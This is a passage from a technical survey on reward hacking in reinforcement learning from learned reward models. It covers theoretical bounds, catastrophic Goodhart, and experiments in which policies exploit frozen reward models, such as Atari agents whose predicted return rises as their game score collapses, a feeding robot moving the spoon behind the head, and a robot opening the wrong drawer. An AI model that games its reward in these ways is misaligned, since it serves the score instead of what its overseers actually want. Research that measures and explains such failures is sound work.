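The coverage ratio $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the training distribution. If the policy gives one answer 50 times as often as the training distribution does, and no other answer has a higher ratio, then $C_\pi = 50$. The policy's accumulated error is the training error with each answer reweighted by its ratio. No weight exceeds $C_\pi$, so the accumulated error is at most $C_\pi$ times the training error. This bound can't be improved without further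 assumptions, because all of the error may be on the answers with the highest ratio.

With an average error of 0.01, the gap between predicted and true return can be at most 0.1 if the ratio is 10, but can reach 10 if the ratio is 1,000. Hopper's spinning policy is a worst case, because its whole gap equals the average error of 0.0015 times the ratio of 732. But the worst case can also require an implausibly large error. If an answer makes up one millionth of the training distribution, its predicted reward would have to be off by 10,000 to account for all of an average error of 0.01.

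*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a related bound for training with a reference penalty. It compares a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on the reward model, and defines regret as the difference in their penalised true returns. It bounds this regret by the variance of the reward model's error over the compared answers, multiplied by a coverage factor.

We can see why from the formula for the penalised optimum. Let $\pi_t$ be the optimum for a reward that moves from the predicted reward at $t = 0$ to the true reward at $t = 1$. For a single prompt, the regret is then exactly

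$$\frac{1}{\beta} \int_0^1 (1 - t)\, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(\hat r - r)\, dt$$

So the regret depends on the error's variance under all the policies between the two optima, but comparisons reveal only its variance over the answers that people compared. If one of these policies often gives answers that the comparisons rarely include, the coverage factor is large and may be infinite.

More comparisons don't help if they cover the wrong choices. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with four actions. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first two actions, one is between the second and third, and none includes the best action. The standard fit has at least a 13 percent chance of favouring one of the first two actions over the best, which results in a loss of 1. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however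 many comparisons of the first two actions people add. Held-out comparisons would do little to reveal this error, because nearly all of them would involve the same two actions. The error of a pessimistic method, which marks down actions that the data cover poorly, shrinks to zero.

If the predicted rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, a reference penalty with weight $\beta$ limits the coverage ratio, because the penalised optimum gives no answer more than $\exp(2B/\beta)$ times its starting probability. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) derives a limit of this kind. If $B = 1$ and the average error under the starting policy is 0.01, a penalty weight of 1 limits the gap between predicted and true return to 0.07, and a weight of 0.5 limits it to 0.55. At a weight of 0.2 the limit is 220, which is no help if the true rewards also lie between −1 and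 1, since the gap then can't exceed 2 anyway.

The same paper has a more encouraging result for online training, where people keep comparing new answers and the program refits the reward model as they do. Under conditions that include a common bound on all candidate rewards, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. The result doesn't apply to a frozen reward model.

### Errors with heavy tails

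If predicted rewards have no upper limit, the penalty no longer limits the coverage ratio, and the outcome depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $\exp(-ax)$ for every positive $a$, as $1/x^3$ does. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if predicted reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high predicted return at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They construct it by taking a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, while keeping everything else in proportion. The average score rises by at least about $c$, because an event of probability $c/t$ now contributes at least $t$. The KL divergence is at most about

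$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{P(\hat r > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows as fast as $t$, and the divergence stays near $c$. Here are the exact values for $c = 10$:

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence if the old chance was $1/t^3$ | KL divergence if the old chance was $\exp(-t)$ |
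|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average predicted reward rises by about 15 in the third column and 10 in the last. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that has barely moved in KL divergence must have almost the same true return as before. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of higher predicted reward and nearly unchanged true return catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Increasing the weight of the reference penalty doesn't prevent it, because the policy can raise the penalised objective without limit at any weight.

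The policy in the table's last heavy-tailed row is even within TRPO's usual limit of 0.01 for a single update. But its highest-scoring answers had a starting probability of $10^{-18}$, so an algorithm that learns from samples would almost certainly never draw one. The theorem also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the return depends only on the final state. These assumptions fit a language model that adds words to a text and gets a score for the finished answer, but not Hopper, which collects rewards along the way.

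Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true return of the penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty weight $\beta$ goes to zero. The tilt $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. When the two are independent and their tails are light enough for both factors to have finite averages, the distribution of true reward shifts exactly as it would without any error.

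Suppose the true reward is normal with variance 1 and the error is normal with variance 4. A total tilt of $T$ raises the true return by $T$ and the predicted return by $5T$, and gives a KL divergence of $2.5T^2$. At a divergence of 10, $T = 2$, so the predicted return has risen by 10 and the true return by 2. Error accounts for four fifths of the predicted gain, but the true return keeps rising as $T$ increases.

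The argument fails without independence, even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. An answer can score 10 by having a true reward of 10, which has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, or by having an ordinary true reward and an error of about 10, which is far more likely. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore picks ordinary answers, and the average true reward stops growing. The paper gives its limit as 0, though direct calculation gives 1.

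El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds the strong form when the error is heavy-tailed and the true goal light-tailed. When both are light-tailed, it finds a benign form, where the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the measure falls to zero. A low correlation between the measure and the goal among top-scoring answers therefore doesn't prove that training has become harmful. The example from Kwa and colleagues shows that light tails don't guarantee the benign form under every kind of dependence.

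### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the small model's scores looked approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were normal, but its scores on 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal too. The test on chatbot texts is closer to real training.

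Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under the chatbot that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average predicted reward by only about 0.026. Selecting the chatbot's higher-scoring answers would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence.

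Both models therefore look light-tailed, which makes catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for them. The evidence is indirect, since the tests measured the predicted reward rather than its error, and the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which heavy optimisation lowered the true reward of language models. By the theorem, this could not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward, so that answers with large positive errors tend to be bad.

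### Why ranking accuracy predicts so little

Accuracy on held-out comparisons counts every misranked pair equally, but some misrankings affect training more than others. Suppose four answers, A to D, have true rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. One reward model gets every pair right except that it puts B above A, so it ranks 83 percent of pairs correctly. Another ranks the answers A, D, C, B and gets 50 percent of pairs right. With a frozen reward model and no reference penalty, exact training converges to the answer the model scores highest. The more accurate model therefore leads to a true reward of 0.8 and the less accurate one to 1.

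Shang and colleagues (2026) classify reward model errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on training with the ordinary policy gradient. The familiar harmful error gives a bad answer the top score. A less obvious one gives a bad answer a score above the policy's average but below the best answer's. If the bad answer starts out much more probable than the best one, the policy can come to give it almost all the probability and stay there for a very long time. The true reward then stalls, even though the reward model ranks the best answer first.

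Shang and colleagues prove that escape takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, where $p$ is the best answer's starting probability. If the middling answer gets the lowest score instead, training takes time of at most order $p^{-1}$. The natural gradient doesn't slow the growth of rare answers, so an exact version of TRPO would escape much sooner. If the best answer scores 1 and the middling answer scores 0.8 but starts out 100,000 times as probable, the best answer overtakes it at a total tilt of $\log(100{,}000)/0.2$, or about 58. Multiplying the initial ratio by ten adds only 11.5 to that total.

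A large difference in starting probabilities isn't always necessary. In an example from *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a suboptimal answer starts out only twice as probable as the best one, and the other answers earn nothing. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, first moves probability from those other answers, mostly to the suboptimal one. Coverage of the best answer becomes exponentially worse before the policy becomes near-optimal, while the expected reward keeps rising. People comparing the current policy's answers during that phase would hardly ever see the best one.

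Shang and colleagues found a similar stall when they trained a small language model with GRPO to satisfy two formatting constraints. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could teach it both. These rewards came from fixed rules, so the stall didn't depend on errors in a learned reward model.

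Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can rank every answer correctly while giving them all nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if scores vary little over the initial policy's answers, the ordinary policy gradient raises both predicted and true reward slowly, however accurate the model is. The same model may give more varied scores to another policy's answers, so the best reward model depends on the policy. This slowdown applies less to TRPO, which rescales each update to use its full KL limit, but when scores differ little, a noisy gradient estimate can easily point the wrong way.

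Shang and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training by training four language models with 13 reward models each. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt, and a separate reward model stood in for the true reward. Their adjusted accuracy doesn't count a misranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't help consistently, so errors on such answers are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts poorly here. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

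### How often the worst case occurs

None of these theorems gives the probability that a training run will go wrong. The hackability theorem shows that a harmful change to the policy exists, but whether TRPO makes that change depends on the gradient of the true return, which nobody can compute without the true reward. The coverage bound is exact only when the policy moves towards the answers with the largest errors. Training on predicted reward makes that more likely than chance, but the bound doesn't measure how much more likely. Kwa and colleagues note that their low-divergence policies are one family among many with high scores, and that the training process determines which kind results. Shang and colleagues' analysis models the training process, but only in a simplified setting.

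Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. They also cited experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that optimising a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. Pan and colleagues wrote those rewards by hand to look for hacking, so the result is little evidence of how often hacking occurs with rewards fitted to human comparisons. Estimating that rate requires training policies on learned rewards in tasks where the experimenter knows the true reward.

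## Simulated tasks with a known reward: fresh labels against frozen ones

In a simulated task, an experimenter can hide the true reward from the agent and still measure it. A program with access to this reward replaces the human judge. It adds up the true reward in each clip of a pair, picks the clip with the higher total, and reports a tie if the totals are equal. The agent trains only on rewards predicted by a model fitted to these answers. The experimenter can then plot predicted and true return together and see exploitation directly.

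The program that supplies the labels makes no mistakes, so labelling errors can't explain a bad result. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the remaining possible causes are that the reward model doesn't fit the data or that the agent fails to maximise the predicted reward. Exploitation doesn't fit neatly into either category. Even if the reward model matches every label and the agent maximises its output, the result will still be bad if the model's errors lie in states that no label covers. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the reward model keeps getting labels for the states that the policy currently visits.

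### Eight robot tasks with TRPO

Christiano and colleagues tested simulated labels on eight robot tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to running on four legs. They trained agents with TRPO on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels, requested throughout training, with five runs for each number. They compared these agents with others trained on the true reward. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they slightly outperformed them.

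The researchers suggest that the learned reward worked better than the true reward because it was better shaped, giving positive rewards to any behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. If crouching usually precedes a good hop, the reward model may reward Hopper for crouching, and the agent then gets useful feedback sooner. So a reward model can differ from the true reward in ways that help training. The advantage was small, though, and each curve averages only five runs.

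These results show that TRPO can train on a learned reward without lasting harm if the reward model keeps getting fresh labels, but they don't rule out brief exploitation. Training was less stable on learned rewards than on the true one. This could be because the policy exploited errors until new labels corrected them, but there are other possible causes, such as a value network that lags behind the changing reward. The published curves show only the true reward, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

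The tasks were also fairly easy for a reward model. The researchers note that a simpler model than theirs would have been enough for these tasks alone.

### What removing each part did

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time. On the robots they used TRPO, 700 simulated labels and five runs for each variant. They tried:

- choosing clips at random instead of by disagreement between networks
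- using one network instead of three, which also meant choosing clips at random
- dropping the penalty on large weights and relying on dropout, which switches off random units during training
- comparing single time steps instead of clips
- fitting the network to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons
- collecting all the labels at the start of training

Random selection beat selection by disagreement on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues don't comment separately on the ensemble or the weight penalty, but they report clear effects for the other three changes.

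With the same number of labels, single time steps worked much worse than clips, and the researchers estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. A likely explanation is that each answer about a pair of robot clips covers between 30 and 120 time steps, whereas one about a pair of single steps covers two. Human confusion can't be the reason, because a program gave the answers.

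On the robots, fitting the true totals also worked much worse than fitting comparisons, even though a total contains more information. Reward sizes vary a lot in these tasks, which makes the totals hard to predict, and the researchers think comparisons reduce this problem. On Atari, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

### Labels from the start of training only

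Runs that collected all their labels at the start also performed poorly. They used as many labels as the normal robot runs, so the difference came from the timing. Christiano and colleagues explain that the distribution of states the policy visits changes during training. Early labels therefore capture only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises this part can behave bizarrely.

In Pong, for example, some agents kept the ball in play endlessly, neither losing points nor scoring. These agents trained with A2C, not TRPO. In the Atari version of this test, the program gave all 5,000 labels before training. An untrained Pong player loses almost every point, so the early clips presumably contained many lost points and very few won ones. The reward model could learn that missing the ball is bad but had little chance to learn that getting it past the opponent is good.

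Such an endless rally scores 0 in the game, halfway between a 21–0 loss (−21) and a 21–0 win (21). The agent learned the half of the task that the labels covered, and then its score stopped improving but did not collapse.

The robot version of the test is the only experiment in this group that used TRPO itself with a frozen reward model. It shows that the step constraint doesn't make up for missing labels. It's weaker evidence of exploitation. The low true return may mean that the policy found behaviour the reward model overrated, or that a reward model fitted mostly to robots falling over gave the policy too little guidance to learn anything. A curve of predicted return would help to decide between these explanations.

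### Frozen reward models in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues published such curves in 2018. Their agent, a variant of DQN, first imitated a few episodes of expert play and then trained on a learned reward in nine Atari games. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 before the main training and 6,300 during it. Training lasted 50 million steps, divided into 500 rounds. They kept the reward model fixed within each round and refitted it to the enlarged set of labels at the end.

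To test the finished reward models, the researchers took the one from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original method in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games the predicted return rose steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

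The same reward model had worked well for the original agent, so good results with one agent don't show that a reward model is safe for another. The labels had come from the states that the original agent visited. A new agent with different random choices can reach other states, where the old labels provide little information.

The researchers found lasting exploitation only when the labels were frozen. With fresh labels, the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but the true score then recovered. They explain that a judge can mark exploitative behaviour as bad once it makes up a noticeable part of what the policy does.

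Their labelling schedule makes this plausible, since it implies about 50 labels per round early in training and about five near the end. If a new exploit fills a tenth of the agent's play, the chance that it appears in at least one of the ten random clips covered by five labels is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent. After three such rounds, the chance is 96 percent. One clip may not be enough to correct the reward model, but the exploit has only a few rounds to grow before labels start to penalise it, whereas in the frozen test it had the remainder of 50 million steps.

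Fresh labels didn't make the reward models accurate in every respect, as a comparison with agents trained on the true reward shows. Both columns give average game scores for the DQN variant with expert demonstrations:

| Game | Learned reward, fresh labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
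| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison, since the labels covered less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. But the Seaquest results suggest a limit of fresh labels. The agent never learned to surface, partly because of how the researchers had changed the game's ending. The comparisons between clips also didn't show how many more points the agent gets for collecting all the divers and bringing them up than for shooting enemies. Fresh labels are good at correcting behaviour that the reward model overrates, because the policy moves towards it and it appears in the clips. The policy avoids behaviour that the model underrates, so new clips seldom show the mistake.

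### New agents on HalfCheetah

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about the frozen test, which the Atari paper covered in half a page. The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The training algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, encourages varied actions and does not limit how far each update can change the policy.

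Every run had 2,000 comparisons, collected in 50 rounds of 40. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds. It trained for 20,000 steps per round in runs of 1 million steps, and for 160,000 in runs of 8 million. For each setting they fitted ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each with the same algorithm and settings.

Longer training between rounds made the original agents better and the new agents worse. A researcher who looked only at the original agents would therefore have preferred the reward models that were least useful for training a new agent.

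In an example with 8 million steps, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running, because the original agent had become skilled early and most comparisons came after that. In an example with 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model in the first example had overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new agent that couldn't yet run.

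If they are right, the failure isn't necessarily exploitation. A new agent may score badly because it has found an overrated behaviour, or because the predicted reward doesn't lead it from stumbling to running. The researchers report the new agents' true return, which would be low in either case. The Atari result is stronger evidence of exploitation because there the predicted return rose as the score fell.

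The effect didn't appear in a 10 by 10 grid with a reward in one corner. Longer training between labels moved the learned reward further from the true one by a standard measure of distance, but the new agents did just as well. The researchers suggest that learning in such a small world tends to either succeed or fail completely, with little room for a gradual decline.

Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robot labels on the behaviour of an untrained policy, which should have given their reward models better coverage of poor behaviour. But they didn't test the finished reward models on new agents, so nobody knows if the models would have passed such a test.

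### False peaks in an unvisited room

Another experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows the cause of failure more clearly. An agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents learned to do this, so their clips contained few visits to the outside room, and the labels did little to constrain the predicted reward there.

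Each new policy was computed directly from the frozen reward model instead of being trained by trial and error, so poor exploration could not keep it from exploiting the model's errors. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, earning very little true reward. In those cases, the network had given some unvisited cells a higher reward than any cell in the inside room, and the policy went to those cells.

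Averaging five networks removed the failure. Across 20 repetitions, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. Suppose one network gives an unvisited cell a reward of 15 and the other four give it 2, while the best visited cells get 10. A policy trained on the first network alone would go to the unvisited cell. The average reward there is only 4.6, so a policy trained on the average would stay on the best visited cells. Averaging works only if the networks make different errors.

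The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agents, which were still getting labels. The 2017 removal tests also measured only the original agents, so even if those agents did as well with one network as with three, the ensemble could have made the finished reward model safer for a new agent.

### Features that happen to match the labels

A reward model can go wrong even with many labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted each reward model to 52,326 comparisons, about 75 times as many as in the 2017 robot runs. The clips came from expert policies with varying amounts of random noise added, so they ranged from good to bad. The researchers then froze the reward models and trained new policies on them in three tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching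 an itch on a person's arm.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on held-out comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Predicted return, policy trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted return, policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return, policy trained on the learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, policy trained on the true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
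| Success, policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

The figures are averages over three runs. In each task, the reward model predicted a higher return for the policy trained on it than for the policy trained on the true reward, even though the latter succeeded far more often. The reinforcement learning algorithm didn't cause the failure, since it did find behaviour with a high predicted reward. This is exploitation as defined here, and it occurred with reward models that would score very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

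The feeding task shows how the error arises. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the person's mouth in centimetres, negative if it is behind. A good reward is $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. But nearly all the clips show the spoon approaching from the front, where $x$ is positive and $-|x|$ equals $-x$. Comparisons between these clips fit both formulas equally well, and the reward model learned something close to $-x$. At 10 centimetres behind the mouth, $-|x|$ gives −10 but $-x$ gives +10, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

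In the arm task, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it also gave a positive weight to the speed of a joint, which plays no part in the true reward. This weight made little difference at the speeds in the clips, but it dominated the predicted reward at the much higher speeds the policy reached.

Tien and colleagues call such inputs distractors and found that removing them drastically improved the policies. In the arm task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. The distractors also increased the KL divergence between the states and actions in the training clips and those the new policy visited. Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted policy quality poorly. Some reward models with over 99 percent accuracy still produced bad policies, and raising the accuracy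 sometimes made the policy worse.

More comparisons between clips of spoons approaching from the front would not distinguish $-x$ from $-|x|$. A few clips with the spoon behind the head would, and a policy trained on the flawed reward produces such clips. This is why fresh labels help more than a larger number of old ones.

### A policy that opens the wrong drawer

Robotics researchers increasingly use large, ready-made reward models that score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction, and they usually freeze these models during training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, on a simulated robot whose task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Unlike the reward models in the earlier studies, these weren't fitted to labels from the simulator, but the simulator still recorded which drawer the robot had actually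 opened.

The researchers trained the policy with PPO, which adjusted its learning rate to aim for a KL divergence of 0.01 in each of the five steps that generate a short sequence of movements. The starting policy opened the right drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts. In 14.1 percent it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
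|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Task completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Each figure is uncertain by about three to five points. The difference in wrong-drawer failures between policies trained on Robometer and those trained on the simulator's measure was 9.2 points, with an uncertainty of 3.8. Without further training, the policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm. Those trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of 120 trials, compared with 10.0 percent for those trained on task completion and 8.3 percent for the starting policy.

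Success rose too, so this isn't overoptimisation in the usual sense. Part of the gain in predicted reward was real, and part came from the reward model's errors. The policy is better overall if opening the wrong drawer is no worse than doing nothing, but it may be worse if that drawer contains something dangerous.

The reward model did well in the usual tests, but most of the failures in them were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. A randomly chosen success got a higher Robometer score than a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time when the failures were limited to wrong-drawer attempts.

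Luo and colleagues explain the outcome with the tilt formula, in which each behaviour's probability grows with the exponential of its predicted reward. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt got the average score for its type, a total tilt of 2 would raise successes from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent. The measured rates after training were 27 and 25 percent. Wrong-drawer failures increase even though they score slightly below successes, because both replace attempts that achieve little.

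The formula needs only the starting policy's behaviour, so the researchers could make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and the researchers predicted that Robometer would make it stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two. The predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them in advance. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the test requires someone to define the harmful behaviour beforehand.

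A further experiment confirms that errors in the reward caused the problem. After each attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, made new images and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing extra. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Making new images without moving the objects back didn't help.

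### Comparing algorithms on one frozen reward model

None of these studies isolates the effect of TRPO's step constraint. The 2017 robot experiments all used TRPO and never removed or varied the constraint. The later studies used other algorithms, but they also changed the tasks, reward models and labels. Together, the studies show that policies exploit frozen reward models under several algorithms, including PPO with a KL target, but not how much more or less exploitation TRPO would have produced.

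Ibarz and colleagues compared their results from DQN without demonstrations with earlier results from actor-critic training. DQN did much better in Enduro, scoring 1,600 to the actor-critic method's 0, but much worse in Beamrider, scoring 3,000 to 10,000. But each agent had its own reward model and fresh labels, 6,800 for DQN and 5,500 for actor-critic, so the scores are weak evidence about how much either agent exploited its reward model's errors.

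Another part of the study by Luo and colleagues offers the closest comparison, using PPO and GRPO with the same frozen reward models. To keep the calculation simple, they left the robot's main network unchanged and trained only a small selector, which in the drawer task chose one of 24 fixed inputs for that network. The robot acted on the wrong object more often in 11 of 20 training runs, and this happened with both algorithms. With GRPO and Robometer on the drawer task, the selector settled on the highest-scoring inputs, opening the wrong drawer became the main kind of failure, and success fell in both runs.

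The tilt formula predicted these results well once the researchers set the total tilt to match each run's gain in predicted reward. Over 26 combinations of training run and test condition, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. This suggests that how far a policy moves towards high predicted reward matters more than which of the two algorithms trains it. In the main drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures also grew with KL divergence from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training would only have delayed them. But the policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the start as those trained on rewards that caused no such increase, so exploitation of a reward model can't be identified from KL divergence alone.

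The method can matter when the differences between methods are greater. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates what happens when three methods raise the same flawed score in an example with a handful of possible outputs. The first method reweights all the outputs freely, the second samples several and keeps the highest-scoring one, and the third can adjust only one setting, much as a change of prompt might. The true reward starts at 0.31. If the score overrates rare, bad outputs, free reweighting raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. Keeping the highest-scoring sample raises it to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. The third method ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on the rare outputs.

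If the score instead overrates an output that is already common, free reweighting and picking the best sample lower the true reward from the start, and the restricted method can bring it down to 0.04. The largest error is 0.9 in both cases, so the difference comes from where the error is. Restricting the policy helps against errors far from its starting behaviour but may not help against errors close by. These are exact calculations for an invented example, not training runs. In language model experiments, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relation between predicted and true scores for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several samples, using a second reward model to supply the "true" scores.

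Engstrom and colleagues traced most of PPO's advantage in reward over TRPO to additions in its code, so if the two methods exploited a frozen reward model differently, those additions could be the cause rather than the step constraint. A cleaner experiment would use TRPO throughout, with one frozen reward model for Hopper and several values of the step limit $\delta$, such as 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.04. If the theory for small tasks carries over, the true return should peak after more updates when the limit is tighter, but at about the same height and the same distance from the starting policy. No published study appears to have run this test.

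## Human judges and deployed systems: errors already present in the labels

Human judges sometimes prefer behaviour that only looks good. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly gives this behaviour a high score, and the policy learns it. Experiments with simulated labels leave out this source of error because a program labels the clips by the true reward.

Let $h(s,a)$ be the reward that best explains the judges' choices. The reward model's error then has two parts:

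$$\hat r - r = (\hat r - h) + (h - r)$$

The reward model's error is the difference between the model and the judges plus the difference between the judges and the actual goal. Simulated labels make the second part zero. More human labels reduce the first part, at least for the kinds of behaviour that people compare, but don't change the second.

Suppose judges compare many pairs of answers, one correct but plain and the other wrong but polished, and choose the polished answer 60 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the polished answer a reward $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ higher. Ten times as many labels would only make that estimate more precise. If the policy initially gives the polished answer 10 percent of the time and the plain one otherwise, a total tilt of 5 raises the polished answer's share to 46 percent.

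The usual checks don't catch this. A reward model that ranks the polished answer first agrees with 60 percent of held-out labels for such pairs, while one that ranks the correct answer first agrees with only 40 percent. A developer who chose the model with higher held-out accuracy would pick the wrong one. Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal the error either, because every network is trained on the same labels and can make the same mistake with high confidence.

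Random mistakes are less dangerous because they can hide a preference but can't reverse it. If judges prefer the better answer 70 percent of the time when they pay attention, but answer at random in a fifth of cases, they still choose the better answer $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 66$ percent of the time. Random answers pull the rate towards one half without crossing it.

### People and programs as judges of robots

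In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels on their robot tasks, using TRPO throughout. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. At the lower end, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 simulated ones.

Each human curve comes from a single run, whereas each simulated curve averages five, so some of the differences may be due to chance. One of the researchers labelled the Reacher and Cheetah tasks because time was short.

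On Ant, human labels did better than simulated ones, apparently because the judges preferred an upright robot. The benchmark's own reward also includes a simple bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

These results are little help in understanding how people judge when the goal is unclear. Contractors had written instructions on what to look for on each robot, usually something plainly visible such as movement to the right, and the benchmark measured much the same thing. That left room for slips and misreadings, but little for disagreement about the goal.

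On the Atari games, where the researchers used A2C, agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer simulated labels. The researchers suggest three possible reasons why the human labels were less effective: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run, and uneven working rates that concentrated the labels in a narrow range of situations. In Enduro, however, the agent trained on human labels outscored one trained on the game's own points. Contractors there tended to reward any progress towards passing another car.

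### When judges try to help

People who reward progress towards a goal can also mislead the agent. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used human labels with expert demonstrations and their variant of DQN. Human labels did about as well as simulated ones in most games, better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

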